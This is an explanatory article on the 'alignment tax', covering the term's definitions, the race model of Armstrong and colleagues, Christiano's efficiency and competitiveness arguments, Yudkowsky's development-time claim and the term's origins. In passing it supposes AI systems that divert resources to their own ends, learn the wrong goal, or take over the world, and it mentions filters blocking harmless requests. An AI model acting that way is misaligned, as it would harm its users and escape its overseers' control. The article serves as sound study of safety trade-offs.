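# The alignment tax: what the term means and where it came from

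## What is an alignment tax?

An alignment tax is the extra money, work and lost performance involved in making an AI system aligned, compared with building or using an unaligned one. An aligned system, roughly, is one that tries to do what its users or developers intend. To make one, people have to write examples, rate answers, run further rounds of training and test the result. The finished system may also be slower or worse at some tasks than it would otherwise have been. If the tax is high, a competitor who skips this work can sell something cheaper or more capable. The phrase grew out of discussions among AI safety researchers about that competition. Some writers say "safety tax" instead, and the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists the two terms as synonyms.

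### Alignment and capability

The researcher Paul Christiano gave the definition of "aligned" closest to the origins of the term "alignment tax". His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he called this property "intent alignment" and gave a stock example of a system that lacks it, one that wants the future to contain a lot of paperclips when people want humanity to flourish.

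This is a claim about motives, not knowledge or skill. Christiano gives the example of an assistant who believes H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, when H prefers oranges. He counts this as aligned. An assistant who knew everything about H would make fewer such mistakes and be a better assistant, but no more aligned. Presumably, a system could also be very good at its work while pursuing something its operator never wanted.

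The concept of an alignment tax depends on separating alignment from capability, because the tax is the capability, or the money that could have bought capability, that a developer gives up to get a system with better aims. If "aligned" just meant "good at its job", any loss of performance would also be a loss of alignment, so there would be no trade-off between them.

In practice the distinction is less clear. Christiano describes his own definition as extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how words like "motive" apply to a machine-learning system, and says the question may not mean much at very low levels of ability. People who measure alignment taxes mostly look at behaviour instead, such as whether a model follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests, or makes things up. Whether a model counts as aligned also depends on whose intentions are considered. When a user asks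 for help with a weapon, somebody could call a model aligned for helping, because the user wants that, or for refusing, because the developer wants that.

### From pretraining to release

Most figures people now quote for alignment taxes concern language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers make these models in stages, and each stage produces a model that others can be compared with.

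The first stage is pretraining. The model starts with random internal settings and is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, describes one such collection, Dolma, which contains three trillion tokens, about 85 percent of them from an archive of web pages called Common Crawl. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model is generally not yet fit for practical use. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about Jeb Bush's governorship, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.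 Tülu 3 405B, a model that had also gone through the later stages, gave only the name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

Those later stages are called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the base model further on questions paired with the desired answers. The training method is still next-token prediction.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next, and it works in three steps:

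1. People look at different answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to give any answer a score.
3. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards the kind that score well.

Lambert also describes a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which applies to tasks such as mathematics where the answer can be checked. The developer then tests the model, adds safeguards such as filters that block certain requests, and releases it.

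Post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, makes a model more capable as well as more aligned, so its cost can't simply be taken as the alignment tax. Olmo 3 is a useful case because its makers, at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, published the whole process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, at a cost of roughly $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went to the base model and 9, or 16 percent, to post-training. That 16 percent is not Olmo's alignment tax, because much of the post-training taught the model to reason step by step, solve mathematical problems and write code, which a developer with no interest in alignment would also have paid for. The 56 days also leave out the research that went into developing the training method, some of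 which may well count toward the tax.

The overlap is also growing. By Lambert's figures, only about 5 percent of the compute for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the newer kind of reinforcement learning famous, went to post-training. He expects the share at the leading developers to keep rising as they use post-training to build ability.

This literature also often discusses helpful-only models, which are assistants trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Developers keep them for internal tests, such as measuring how much a model could help someone build a weapon, which is hard to learn from a model that declines to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a helpful-only version that existed during training and had no safeguards. A helpful-only model has been through most of the same training as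 the public product, so it is very different from a base model, although writers have treated both as "the unaligned model".

### Two readings of one definition

"Extra cost relative to an unaligned alternative" can mean two things, depending on what one holds fixed. Suppose first that both systems must reach the same performance. The tax is then a difference in cost:

*tax = cost of the aligned system − cost of the unaligned system, at equal performance*

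Or suppose that both get the same budget. The tax is then a difference in performance, with the order of the terms reversed so that a loss comes out positive:

*tax = performance of the unaligned system − performance of the aligned system, at equal cost*

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Two systems, one aligned and one not, take a test of 100 questions, and each scores higher when its operator spends more on compute.

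| Spent on compute | Unaligned system | Aligned system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 80 correct | 76 correct |
| 150 dollars | 84 correct | 80 correct |

When 100 dollars is spent on each system, the aligned one answers 76 questions correctly and the other answers 80, a tax of 5 percent. An operator who needs 80 correct answers has to pay 150 dollars for the aligned system instead of 100 for the other, a tax of 50 percent. Both figures are correct. They differ because, at this point, another 50 dollars of compute yields only four more correct answers. If five dollars had been enough to recover those four answers, the tax would have been 5 percent by either measure.

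Converting one number into the other therefore requires knowing how performance rises with spending. Sometimes no conversion is possible. If the aligned system in the example instead leveled off at 78 correct answers however much its operator spent, the loss at 100 dollars would still be four questions, but no amount of spending would match the unaligned system's 80.

Writers use both readings, sometimes in the same piece. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, says there is a performance tax on a capability if an unaligned model scores Z on it and the aligned model scores a lower Z′. He considers it more natural to measure the tax by how much more compute the aligned model needs, when answering, to get back to Z. If it needs T percent more, the tax is T percent. Both measures apply to one capability at a time. A model could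 get worse at translation but not at programming, so "the" alignment tax of that model would be a list of numbers or some average of them.

*Who Pays More for Safety* (2026) applies the performance reading without using test scores. It measures the alignment tax in each language as the probability that the unaligned model's answer is more helpful than the aligned model's. This tracks something users would notice, but if the two models were equally good and every comparison had to have a winner, the measure would be one half instead of zero. The paper's second measure avoids this problem by subtracting the figure for English from the figure for each other language. It shows which speakers bear a larger tax than English speakers, but not how large the tax is for English speakers themselves.

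### No tax and total tax

The alignment tax entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI alignment took place, describes two extremes. In the "No Tax" case, a system loses no performance when it is aligned, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. In the "Max Tax" case, the system loses all of its performance. Alignment is then impossible for practical purposes, and the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. According to the entry, reality is likely to fall somewhere in between.

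These two cases show why the size of the tax matters. Near the first, even a developer indifferent to safety would release the aligned system out of self-interest. Near the second, unaligned systems would stay out of use only if people were willing to forgo AI altogether.

The LessWrong entry mixes the two readings, though. It defines the tax as a cost but describes both extremes in terms of lost performance. This matters most in the "no tax" case. A model could match its unaligned rival on every test but still have needed an extra year of work and a large team of human raters, which would give a company in a hurry a strong reason to skip alignment. The conclusion therefore follows only if the tax is also zero on the cost reading. Zero may not be the best case, either. Leike notes that alignment training has sometimes raised benchmark scores, which makes the tax negative, and *The case for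 a negative alignment tax* responds to the entry on this point.

### Which cost, and compared with what?

The word "tax" is a metaphor, since no authority collects the cost. According to LessWrong's entry, the word can mislead because the cost may consist of developers' time, extra compute or lower performance as well as money. For example, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's own estimate of the extra compute used by a new safety monitoring system. Monitoring would not count as alignment on Christiano's strict definition, which excludes measures that merely contain a system with the wrong aims. But the developer still bears the cost, and everyday use of "alignment tax" is loose enough to include it.

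Readers therefore need to know what a figure for an alignment tax measures. One model may need 20 percent more compute, score four points lower on a test and be released three months later because of alignment work, and these effects matter to different people.

The alignment tax also depends on what the aligned system is compared with. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Fable, the version on general sale, has stricter safeguards, and Anthropic expects its filters to block some harmless cybersecurity requests. For a security engineer with such a request, Fable is worse than Mythos, and the difference is a tax. But Fable is far more useful to nearly any customer than the base model both were developed from, so in that comparison the tax is negative.

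Strictly speaking, both of these comparisons differ from the one in the definition. The definition compares an aligned system with the unaligned counterfactual, which is the system that would exist, or that people would be using, if nobody had put any resources into alignment. Usually nobody has built that system, so a study has to use a real model in its place, called the baseline. The size of the tax, and sometimes its sign, depends on the model chosen.

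## How was the cost of safe AI described before it had this name?

Researchers compared safe AI with a less careful rival before they used the term "alignment tax". Four texts from roughly 2013 to 2017 make that comparison without the term, and each measures the disadvantage of safety in a different unit.

### Points in a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest between several teams to build the first powerful AI. They worked out how much caution each team would choose if caution reduced its chance of winning. The report came from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University.

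Each team has a capability, *c*, and picks a level of safety precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). Its score is

*score = c − s*

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions matter.

The model needs three more quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
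- *µ* (the Greek letter mu) sets the range of capability. Each team's *c* is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

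*µ* should be compared with 1, the number of points a team loses by going from no precautions to full ones, rather than read as a measure of how good the teams are. If *µ* is 1, that loss equals the gap between the most capable possible team and the least capable. If *µ* is 10, the loss is a tenth of the gap.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research at the time, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Because all the teams are in the same position, one can look for a Nash equilibrium (a set of choices where no team gains by changing only its own) in which every team picks the same *s*.

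To find it, suppose one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount, *ε*.

1. The team's chance of winning was 1/*n*. It rises by *ε*/*µ*, because a small lead in score overtakes more rivals when capabilities lie in a narrow range.
2. Winning is worth *s* on average, since the AI succeeds with probability *s*. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the cut brings an expected gain of *ε* × *se*/*µ*.
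3. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous by *ε*. This only matters if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

At the equilibrium the gain and the loss cancel out, so *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s = µ / (en)*

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses full safety. Each team can gain by cutting precautions slightly when the teams are more careful than the formula requires, or by adding some back when they are less careful.

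With *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 and two teams, *s* is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is also 50 percent. As a check, suppose one team lowers its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so it gains 0.005. But its AI is also 0.01 more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005.

With five teams, the safety level *s* falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The number of teams affects only the third step of the calculation. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning seldom suffers from its own carelessness, so it has less reason to be careful. Lower enmity raises safety. Halving *e* to 0.5 brings two teams to full safety and raises *s* to 0.4 for five.

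Disaster becomes more likely when the teams know more. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader picks safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by going below *s* − Δ. The second team gets *s*(1 − *e*) by staying behind, so overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore takes as many precautions as its lead allows. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, the average lead between two teams is a third of a point, and the chance of disaster is two thirds instead of a half. With five teams, it is five sixths. The formulas give the same two figures if each team knows only its own capability.

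These probabilities are not forecasts, because they depend on an assumed trade-off between safety and score. In the model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, for every team and at every level of safety, so the last precaution lowers the score as much as the first. Real precautions probably don't work like this, since a sensible team would start with the ones that lower its score least. Armstrong and colleagues didn't measure the effect of any real precaution, and they present the model as a simplification. It can show what happens if safety lowers scores by a lot relative to the differences between teams, but it can't show whether real precautions have that effect.

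Armstrong and colleagues use the model to suggest where to intervene. They think the technology largely determines *µ*, so the best hope may be to steer research towards approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks. In later terms, they were recommending technologies with a low alignment tax. They also suggest building trust to reduce enmity, and merging teams.

### The efficiency gap

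Paul Christiano considered an economy in which safe and unsafe systems continue to operate side by side, unlike the race model, where the contest ends once somebody wins. His essay *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, probably from about 2015, also appeared on Arbital, a website explaining mathematics and AI alignment. It divides answers to AI risk into technical ones, which give people systems that are both safe and efficient, and social ones, which keep people from using unsafe systems. Progress on one can make up for weakness on the other.

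Christiano measures a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task. If the cheapest system costs 9 dollars to run and a safe one costs 10, the safe one is 90 percent efficient. If the safe one costs 90 dollars, it is ten times as expensive as the cheapest. This is the alignment tax in the sense of added cost for the same performance.

He measures safety separately, as the fraction of a system's output that its user can expect to capture. The rest goes to the system's other ends. A trading program that earns money for its owner but diverts a fifth of it to its own purposes would have a safety of 0.8. He notes that many futurists expect real systems to be either almost entirely safe or almost entirely unsafe. The measure can still take middle values, because a system equally likely to be either has an expected safety of about 0.5.

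With these definitions, we can work out when a self-interested user would choose an unsafe system. Suppose that for a given budget the best unsafe system produces 100 units of output and a fully safe one produces 90. The user does better with the unsafe system if it diverts fewer than 10 units. If the safe system produces only 10 units, the efficiency gap is so wide that the user does better even with an unsafe system that diverts 89. Christiano lists other reasons people might choose an unsafe system, including that they share its values or are trading with somebody who does.

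The larger worry is that, over time, people who invest in the more efficient systems see their resources grow faster, so their share of the world's resources keeps rising. Christiano estimates that, in the current world, a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply its holder's relative influence by 30 to 1,000 every decade. The low figure comes from comparing the advantage with average economic growth, and the high one from comparing it with the returns on other investments.

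He doesn't show the arithmetic, but it is easy to reproduce roughly. Let ordinary resources grow at a rate *g* per year, compounding continuously, and let the resources in unsafe systems grow at 10*g*. After ten years the ratio between them has increased by a factor of

*exp(9g × 10)*

where *exp* is the exponential function. If *g* is 4 percent, about the pace of a growing economy, the factor is 37. If *g* is 7.5 percent, closer to the return on shares in a good period, it is about 850. Someone who put a thousandth of the world's resources into unsafe systems would hold more than half of everything after two decades even at the lower rate, provided nobody intervened.

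If the advantage is only 10 percent, the unsafe resources grow at 1.1*g*, and over a decade their relative size increases by about 4 percent at the lower rate and 8 percent at the higher one. Unsafe resources that began as a thousandth of the world's total would still be roughly a thousandth after twenty years, which would leave governments and companies a lot of time to respond.

Christiano thinks there is a good chance that society could handle a 10 percent gap, and that it is "pretty unlikely" to handle a tenfold one. His reasoning is partly about growth rates, but he also expects some informal coordination among researchers, many of whom would rather work on projects they believe help people. This would make unsafe projects slightly harder to carry out, which might offset a slight advantage. If the gap were modest, regulation in the most efficient jurisdictions could also be enough, without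 an international agreement. If unsafe systems were many times more efficient, a ban on them would have to hold nearly everywhere, despite a very strong temptation to break it. He compares this with nuclear disarmament and says he would be surprised if countries managed such a ban.

The compounding argument is good evidence that a tenfold gap would be dangerous in an economy like the one he describes. It doesn't establish where, between 10 percent and tenfold, society would stop coping. It also relies on the unsafe systems being ten times as productive at all kinds of work, and on their owners reinvesting the proceeds. A system ten times better at only one narrow task would soon run out of profitable uses.

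Christiano concludes that researchers would achieve more by raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10 percent to 90 percent than from 1 percent to 10, because at 10 percent the gap is still too wide for society to handle. He considers going from 90 percent to 100 less urgent, since society has a good chance of handling the remaining gap. He adds that human labour will become a growing part of the problem. As AI gets cheaper relative to people, a system that needs a person to check its work falls further behind one that doesn't, even if the checking takes no longer.

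He makes an exception for very fast AI progress. If a project could go from an unimpressive system to a vastly superhuman one in days or weeks, it might take over the world before anyone else caught up. A tenfold loss of efficiency could then mean taking ten weeks instead of one, which would matter only if a competitor were close behind. He thinks this is unlikely, but people who expect it have reason to care about raising efficiency from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. The size of a tolerable tax therefore depends partly on how quickly one expects AI to develop.

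### Competitive alignment

About two years later, Christiano (2017) set researchers a stricter target in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, asking for alignment methods that are secure, scalable and competitive. A secure method works acceptably even when an adversary controls the system's surroundings. A scalable method keeps working as the underlying learning techniques improve, and a competitive one adds as little as possible to the cost of building and using AI.

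Avoiding unsafe AI is easy, he points out, because one can always build a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much one gives up. Ideally, a developer could make an aligned system (he calls it "benign") that is as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means. Such a system would be no slower or more expensive, and it wouldn't need extra engineering for each new area of use, or much more data or computation. The alignment method also wouldn't stop developers from using whatever techniques work best.

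Christiano then gives a more exact test, which allows for some extra cost. He counts a method as successful if its costs are "sublinear", meaning that the share of resources needed for alignment research and operating overhead shrinks towards zero as AI systems become more powerful.

For example, suppose a system costs $1 million in total, of which $100,000, or 10 percent, goes to alignment. A much more powerful successor costs $100 million. If aligning the successor costs $1 million, alignment's share has fallen to 1 percent and the method is on course to pass, even though alignment costs ten times as much as before. If it costs $10 million, the share is still 10 percent, and a method whose share stays at that level fails.

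So the test depends more on whether the tax is falling than on how large it is. A method with a 50 percent overhead today could pass if the overhead kept falling, but a method with a permanent 2 percent overhead would fail. This is odd, because in his earlier essay he thought society could probably live with a 10 percent gap.

Christiano says the requirement is strict because an alignment method's overhead is hard to predict. Suppose a method works only if developers avoid some way of training AI. This might put them at a disadvantage, but how large a disadvantage depends on how useful the forbidden technique turns out to be, which nobody knows in advance. It is easy to assume the overhead will probably be acceptable, and requiring it to vanish leaves less room for such wishful thinking. He also believes that a method that works with every technique researchers can foresee is more likely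 to work with ones they can't.

The other reason is that a careful developer using an uncompetitive method can't solve the problem alone. If the safe way of building AI is more expensive, by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the most risk, or from people who want an unaligned system. This resembles the race model, but without a formula. Everybody might prefer that all developers pay for safety, yet each developer could still have a reason not to.

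Governments could require the spending, or restrict which systems companies may deploy. Christiano calls enforcing such rules within one country "already a huge headache". Enforcing them between countries is harder, because a country that slowed its AI industry would risk falling behind a less cautious one. He accepts that society will be able and willing to pay something for alignment. But the more alignment costs, the harder it is to reach the necessary agreement, and he thinks researchers should make that agreement as easy as they can.

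This second argument is a convincing reason to prefer methods with low overhead, but it doesn't show that the overhead has to approach zero. If society will accept some overhead, a small permanent amount might do no harm. The case for the strict version therefore depends on the first argument, about how badly people estimate overhead.

Christiano reposted the essay in 2019, and a commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, questioned its standard. He thought the three requirements look very hard to satisfy and don't seem strictly necessary for good outcomes. Christiano had argued that if the requirements are impossible to meet, finding out exactly why would be valuable because it would help society prepare for a world without a complete solution. The commenter replied that researchers could spend years looking for a method they can show to be robust without finding one or discovering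 a fundamental obstacle, and that most of this work would be useless if the systems people train turned out to be robust enough in practice to avoid a catastrophe.

The example is about security, but the same thing could happen with competitiveness. Researchers might reject a method with a 5 percent overhead and spend a decade looking for one whose overhead vanishes, when 5 percent would have been acceptable. The commenter is tentative, though, and attributes the doubt to pessimism about purely conceptual work while admitting that conceptual thinking has sometimes been very important. The two sides differ about how to do research under uncertainty, and neither says how large a permanent tax would be too large.

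### Years of development

*Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes the cost in calendar time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, published the piece on Arbital as a proposition for readers to vote on. It appeared in February 2017, the same month as Christiano's list of requirements.

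The proposition compares two projects with the same ideas about how to make AI capable and similar computing resources. One builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but staying careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. The other cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky claims that the aligned project will typically take at least 50 percent or two years longer, whichever is less.

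The last condition makes a big difference for long projects:

| Time the corner-cutting project takes | 50 percent longer | Two years longer | Least time the aligned project takes, on Yudkowsky's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| 4 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| 10 years | 15 years | 12 years | 12 years |

The claimed delay is a percentage of the project's length for projects shorter than four years and a fixed two years for longer ones. Two years is only 20 percent of a ten-year project.

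The claim assumes that both projects have the same knowledge and computers, so the delay is due to alignment rather than ordinary advantages such as better hardware. The 25 percent condition is quite a low bar for safety, since the careful project can still fail almost three times out of four. A 90 percent chance of success would presumably require a longer delay. The claim is about the usual case, so a single project that aligned its AI quickly wouldn't refute it.

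Yudkowsky was writing for people who already accepted the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, but who doubted that giving it good goals would take much longer. Drawing mostly on ordinary engineering, he argues that a strong demand for safety, or for working correctly the first time in conditions nobody can test beforehand, normally adds at least 50% to development time. An AI project would face several such demands at once.

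His examples include space probes, which engineers check with extraordinary care because they can't repair them after launch. Rockets would be far cheaper if it didn't matter whether they exploded. NASA has produced almost bug-free software for some projects, at about 100 times the usual cost per line. OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, has to keep its code smaller than that of some Linux projects, and he guesses that approving each piece took much more than 50 percent longer. He also compares surgery on people with equally complex operations on large plants, where killing one in ten would be acceptable.

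These analogies support the direction of the claim better than its size. Yudkowsky offers them from general knowledge, without data on how long comparable projects took, and several aren't about time at all. The NASA figure, for example, is a cost per line of code, and a large enough team might write expensive code without finishing much later. On the other hand, some of the differences he lists are much larger than 50 percent, so if the analogies apply at all, they suggest he could have claimed a larger figure.

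Whether they apply depends largely on how alignment fits into the rest of the system. Yudkowsky compares it to a critical feature that affects every aspect of a program. If he is right, developers can't leave it until the end, and every design decision takes longer. If they can build a capable system first and align it afterwards, the delay could be short. Olmo 3's short post-training suggests that current language models are closer to the second case. But this is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which is what Yudkowsky had in mind.

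He also describes what might slow down an advanced project. Programmers might let the AI improve only small parts of itself that they can safely leave unexamined, and do the rest of the work by hand. They might build a second AI to inspect the first. If a person has to approve all major actions, the project can go no faster than that person can approve them. The team couldn't rent computers from Amazon if it didn't trust Amazon with its code. When something strange happened, the team would have to stop and find out why, while a careless team would try patches until the program ran again.

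Yudkowsky argues more generally that engineers who don't fully understand a system can't tell which part is about to fail, so they have to strengthen all of it. Nobody knew in advance that the Space Shuttle's rubber seals, called O-rings, would be the part that behaved unexpectedly. He doesn't want the argument to depend on his own list of precautions, since anyone with a serious plan for aligning an AI would bring a costly list, even if it differed from his.

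His last argument is that people are regularly too optimistic about how long projects take. He recalls an experiment in which students' average-case predictions were indistinguishable from their best-case predictions, while the actual results tended to be slightly worse than their worst-case predictions. AI has a history of this too, and he mentions the story of researchers who gave computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project. He suspects that people who expect alignment to add little time are imagining that everything goes well.

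That may be true, but the corner-cutting project would run late as well. If both projects take twice as long as their managers expect, the aligned one is still behind by the same percentage. Optimism makes people underestimate that percentage only if alignment work overruns by a larger factor than the rest of the work. Yudkowsky has some reason to think it would, because alignment is newer and harder to test, but the experiment with the students doesn't show this.

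### Comparing the four prices

The four texts charge for safety in race position, efficiency, overhead and time. They also have different grounds for the amounts they mention.

| Text | What safety costs | How much | Where the amount comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Position in a race | One point of score for each unit of safety | An assumption of the model |
| Christiano, about 2015 | Efficiency | Society could probably handle 10 percent, but probably not tenfold | A judgement, supported by an argument about growth |
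| Christiano, 2017 | Overhead, as a share of resources | It should shrink towards zero | A target for research |
| Yudkowsky | Development time | At least 50 percent or two years, whichever is less | Engineering analogies and a list of likely delays |

Only Yudkowsky estimates what alignment will cost. Christiano's 10 percent is a guess about what society could bear, and his later standard describes what researchers should aim for, so Yudkowsky's 50 percent doesn't contradict either of them. Yudkowsky is also describing a delay, which happens once, while Christiano is describing inefficiency, which recurs every time the system runs. A project that finished two years late could in principle produce an AI with no efficiency gap.

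How much harm a given tax does also depends on the kind of competition. In the race model only the order of finish counts, so a team with a large enough lead can take full precautions and still win. A team that delayed by two years would still win if its nearest rival were three years behind, but could lose if the rival were only one year behind. In Christiano's growing economy the competition never ends, and a lead gives only temporary protection against a persistent efficiency gap. All four texts are rather vague about the unaligned rival, which Christiano later tried to remedy in "An unaligned benchmark".

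## Who introduced the term, and what did they mean by it?

Paul Christiano brought the term "alignment tax" into wider use with a 2019 talk at EA Global San Francisco, an effective altruism conference. That October he posted the main slide on LessWrong as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). The text of the talk followed in April 2020 as *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), so later citations give two dates for the same talk.

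Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* quotes Christiano's explanation of the term. He wants an AI that is robustly trying to do what he wants, and he also wants one that is competent or intelligent. If the two goals are in some tension, he might be tempted to compromise on the first. The alignment tax is "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

This compares the best AI he could have if he insisted on alignment with the best he could have if he didn't. The two might have completely different designs. Many later studies compare a single model before and after some training, which is a narrower comparison.

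Christiano talks about competence, so his words fit the performance reading of the definition better than the cost reading. But in the rest of the talk he treats the tax as something that companies and governments could agree to pay, which could also apply to money or time.

### Did Yudkowsky coin it?

In the talk, Christiano attributed the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Wiktionary. People sometimes say that Yudkowsky had the idea and Christiano popularised the term. This is probably about right, although there is little written evidence for Yudkowsky's part.

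Yudkowsky's February 2017 page on Arbital could explain why Christiano credited him with the idea, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky coined the phrase. The page is about how much longer an aligned project takes than one that cuts corners. Armstrong and colleagues had made this kind of comparison in 2013, and Christiano himself had in about 2015. Yudkowsky doesn't call the extra time a tax. The closest he comes is "premium", when he guesses that the real premium on safety for hospital equipment is still over 50 percent if one ignores the bureaucracy. He may have used the phrase "alignment tax" in conversation, or in a comment that nobody has cited since.

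Wiktionary dates the talk to 29 August 2019 and calls it the first attestation of the term, which means only that its volunteer editors found no earlier quotation. The entries on the EA Forum, LessWrong and Wiktionary cite no earlier use of "alignment tax" or "safety tax" by Yudkowsky or anyone else. But Christiano credited another person in the talk, so the idea is older than the talk and the phrase may be too.

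### The diagram

Christiano's slide starts from the goal of making AI go well and breaks it into smaller problems. Its upper levels look like this:

- Make AI competent
- Make AI aligned
  - Pay the alignment tax
  - Reduce the alignment tax
    - Advance algorithms that are easier to align
    - Make existing algorithms alignable
      - Planning
      - Deduction
      - Learning
- Cope with the impacts of AI

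Christiano separates competence from alignment because a system can try to help and fail. He expects competence to improve as the technology advances, but thinks alignment is likely to remain a problem even for sophisticated systems. Coping with impacts covers what can go wrong when both are solved. Two countries could still go to war, for example, even if each had a capable AI that faithfully did what its government wanted.

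The lowest level lists things an intelligent system might do, each of which could go wrong in its own way. For example, a planning algorithm might evaluate options by a standard people don't share, or a deduction algorithm might reason correctly from badly chosen axioms.

Christiano divides learning further, into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means finding a training objective that rewards the behaviour people want, and inner alignment means making sure the trained system pursues that objective. Suppose developers train a program to reach the exit of a maze, and a red arrow marks the exit in every training maze. Even if the objective is fine, the program could learn to head for red arrows and go to the wrong place when somebody moves the arrow.

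Outer alignment is easier when a human teacher understands the task well enough to demonstrate it or judge the result than when the AI has to do things that no teacher understands. If the only known alignment methods relied on a human teacher, an aligned system might keep up with its rivals on ordinary work but fall behind on anything beyond human understanding, and its tax would grow as the rivals improved. A small tax on today's systems is therefore weak evidence that the tax will be small later.

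### Paying the tax and reducing it

Getting the tax paid requires persuading companies and policymakers that alignment is worth the tax, or negotiating agreements so that those who pay it aren't undercut by those who don't. Reducing the tax requires technical research to find aligned methods that are roughly competitive with unaligned ones. Christiano's essay from about 2015 divides social and technical approaches in a similar way.

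Suppose an aligned system costs 110 million dollars and an equally good unaligned one costs 100 million. A law could force every developer to build the aligned one and pay the tax, which would still be 10 million. A better alignment method might instead cut the cost of the aligned system to 102 million. The tax would then be 2 million, and more developers might pay it voluntarily.

In a comment under Christiano's post, Rohin Shah pointed out that policy work appears in two places in the diagram, under paying the tax and under coping with impacts, and that better coordination often helps with both. His example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. The debate over its release led researchers to develop ways to detect machine-written text and to coordinate on when not to release a model. Shah counts the detection work as paying a technical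 tax and the coordination as handling impacts. It isn't always clear where a policy belongs, though, and one could easily swap these two, since a detector helps society cope with models already in use and withholding a model is a tax on its developer.

Christiano says researchers can reduce the tax either by improving the capabilities of algorithms that are easier to align, or by finding a way to align the algorithms that already work best. Someone might choose the first approach because they think AI is easier to align when people understand the models it reasons with and can read its beliefs about the world. He contrasts this kind of AI with black boxes that developers optimise until they perform well. Christiano said this view was not very unusual among academics, and that it described the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

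Suppose the best black box scores 100 on some measure of ability but nobody can align it, while the best readable system is aligned but scores 60. The tax is then 40 points. Researchers could cut it to 10 by improving the readable system until it scores 90, or by finding a way to align the black box that lowers its score by only 10 points.

If the black box also improves by 30 points in the meantime, the gap between it and the readable system stays the same. This is why the EA Forum entry on the alignment tax describes the aim as "differentially" advancing alignable algorithms, meaning advancing them faster than the rest. That is difficult when most of the field is working on the rest. Researchers who try to align the leading algorithms avoid this problem, but they may have to start again if a different kind of algorithm takes the lead. Christiano was mostly thinking about aligning systems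 that learn. The language models that people now measure are also opaque learned systems, so most current figures concern attempts to align existing algorithms. They provide little evidence about the alignment tax of building a different kind of AI.

### Why competence has no tax

Shah also noticed that Christiano's diagram applies the tax to alignment but not to competence or to coping with impacts. He thought the diagram left out a tax on coping for lack of space, because he expected coping to take extra work too, some of it perhaps not technical.

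Leaving competence out makes sense if the tax is a difference between two systems. A developer with no interest in alignment would also pay for competence, as with Olmo 3's training in mathematics and code, so that expense cancels out.

Shah broadly agreed with the emphasis on alignment. He hoped that a powerful system with the right motives would check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, so that flaws in its abilities would matter less. Developers might still need to verify such a system, look inside it, or train it on inputs designed to make it fail, to be sure that it was reliably aligned.

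This means the same technique can count towards the tax in one case and not in another. If engineers test a medical AI to find scans it misreads, they are working on its competence. Testing whether it tells doctors what they want to hear is work on its alignment, so that counts towards the tax.
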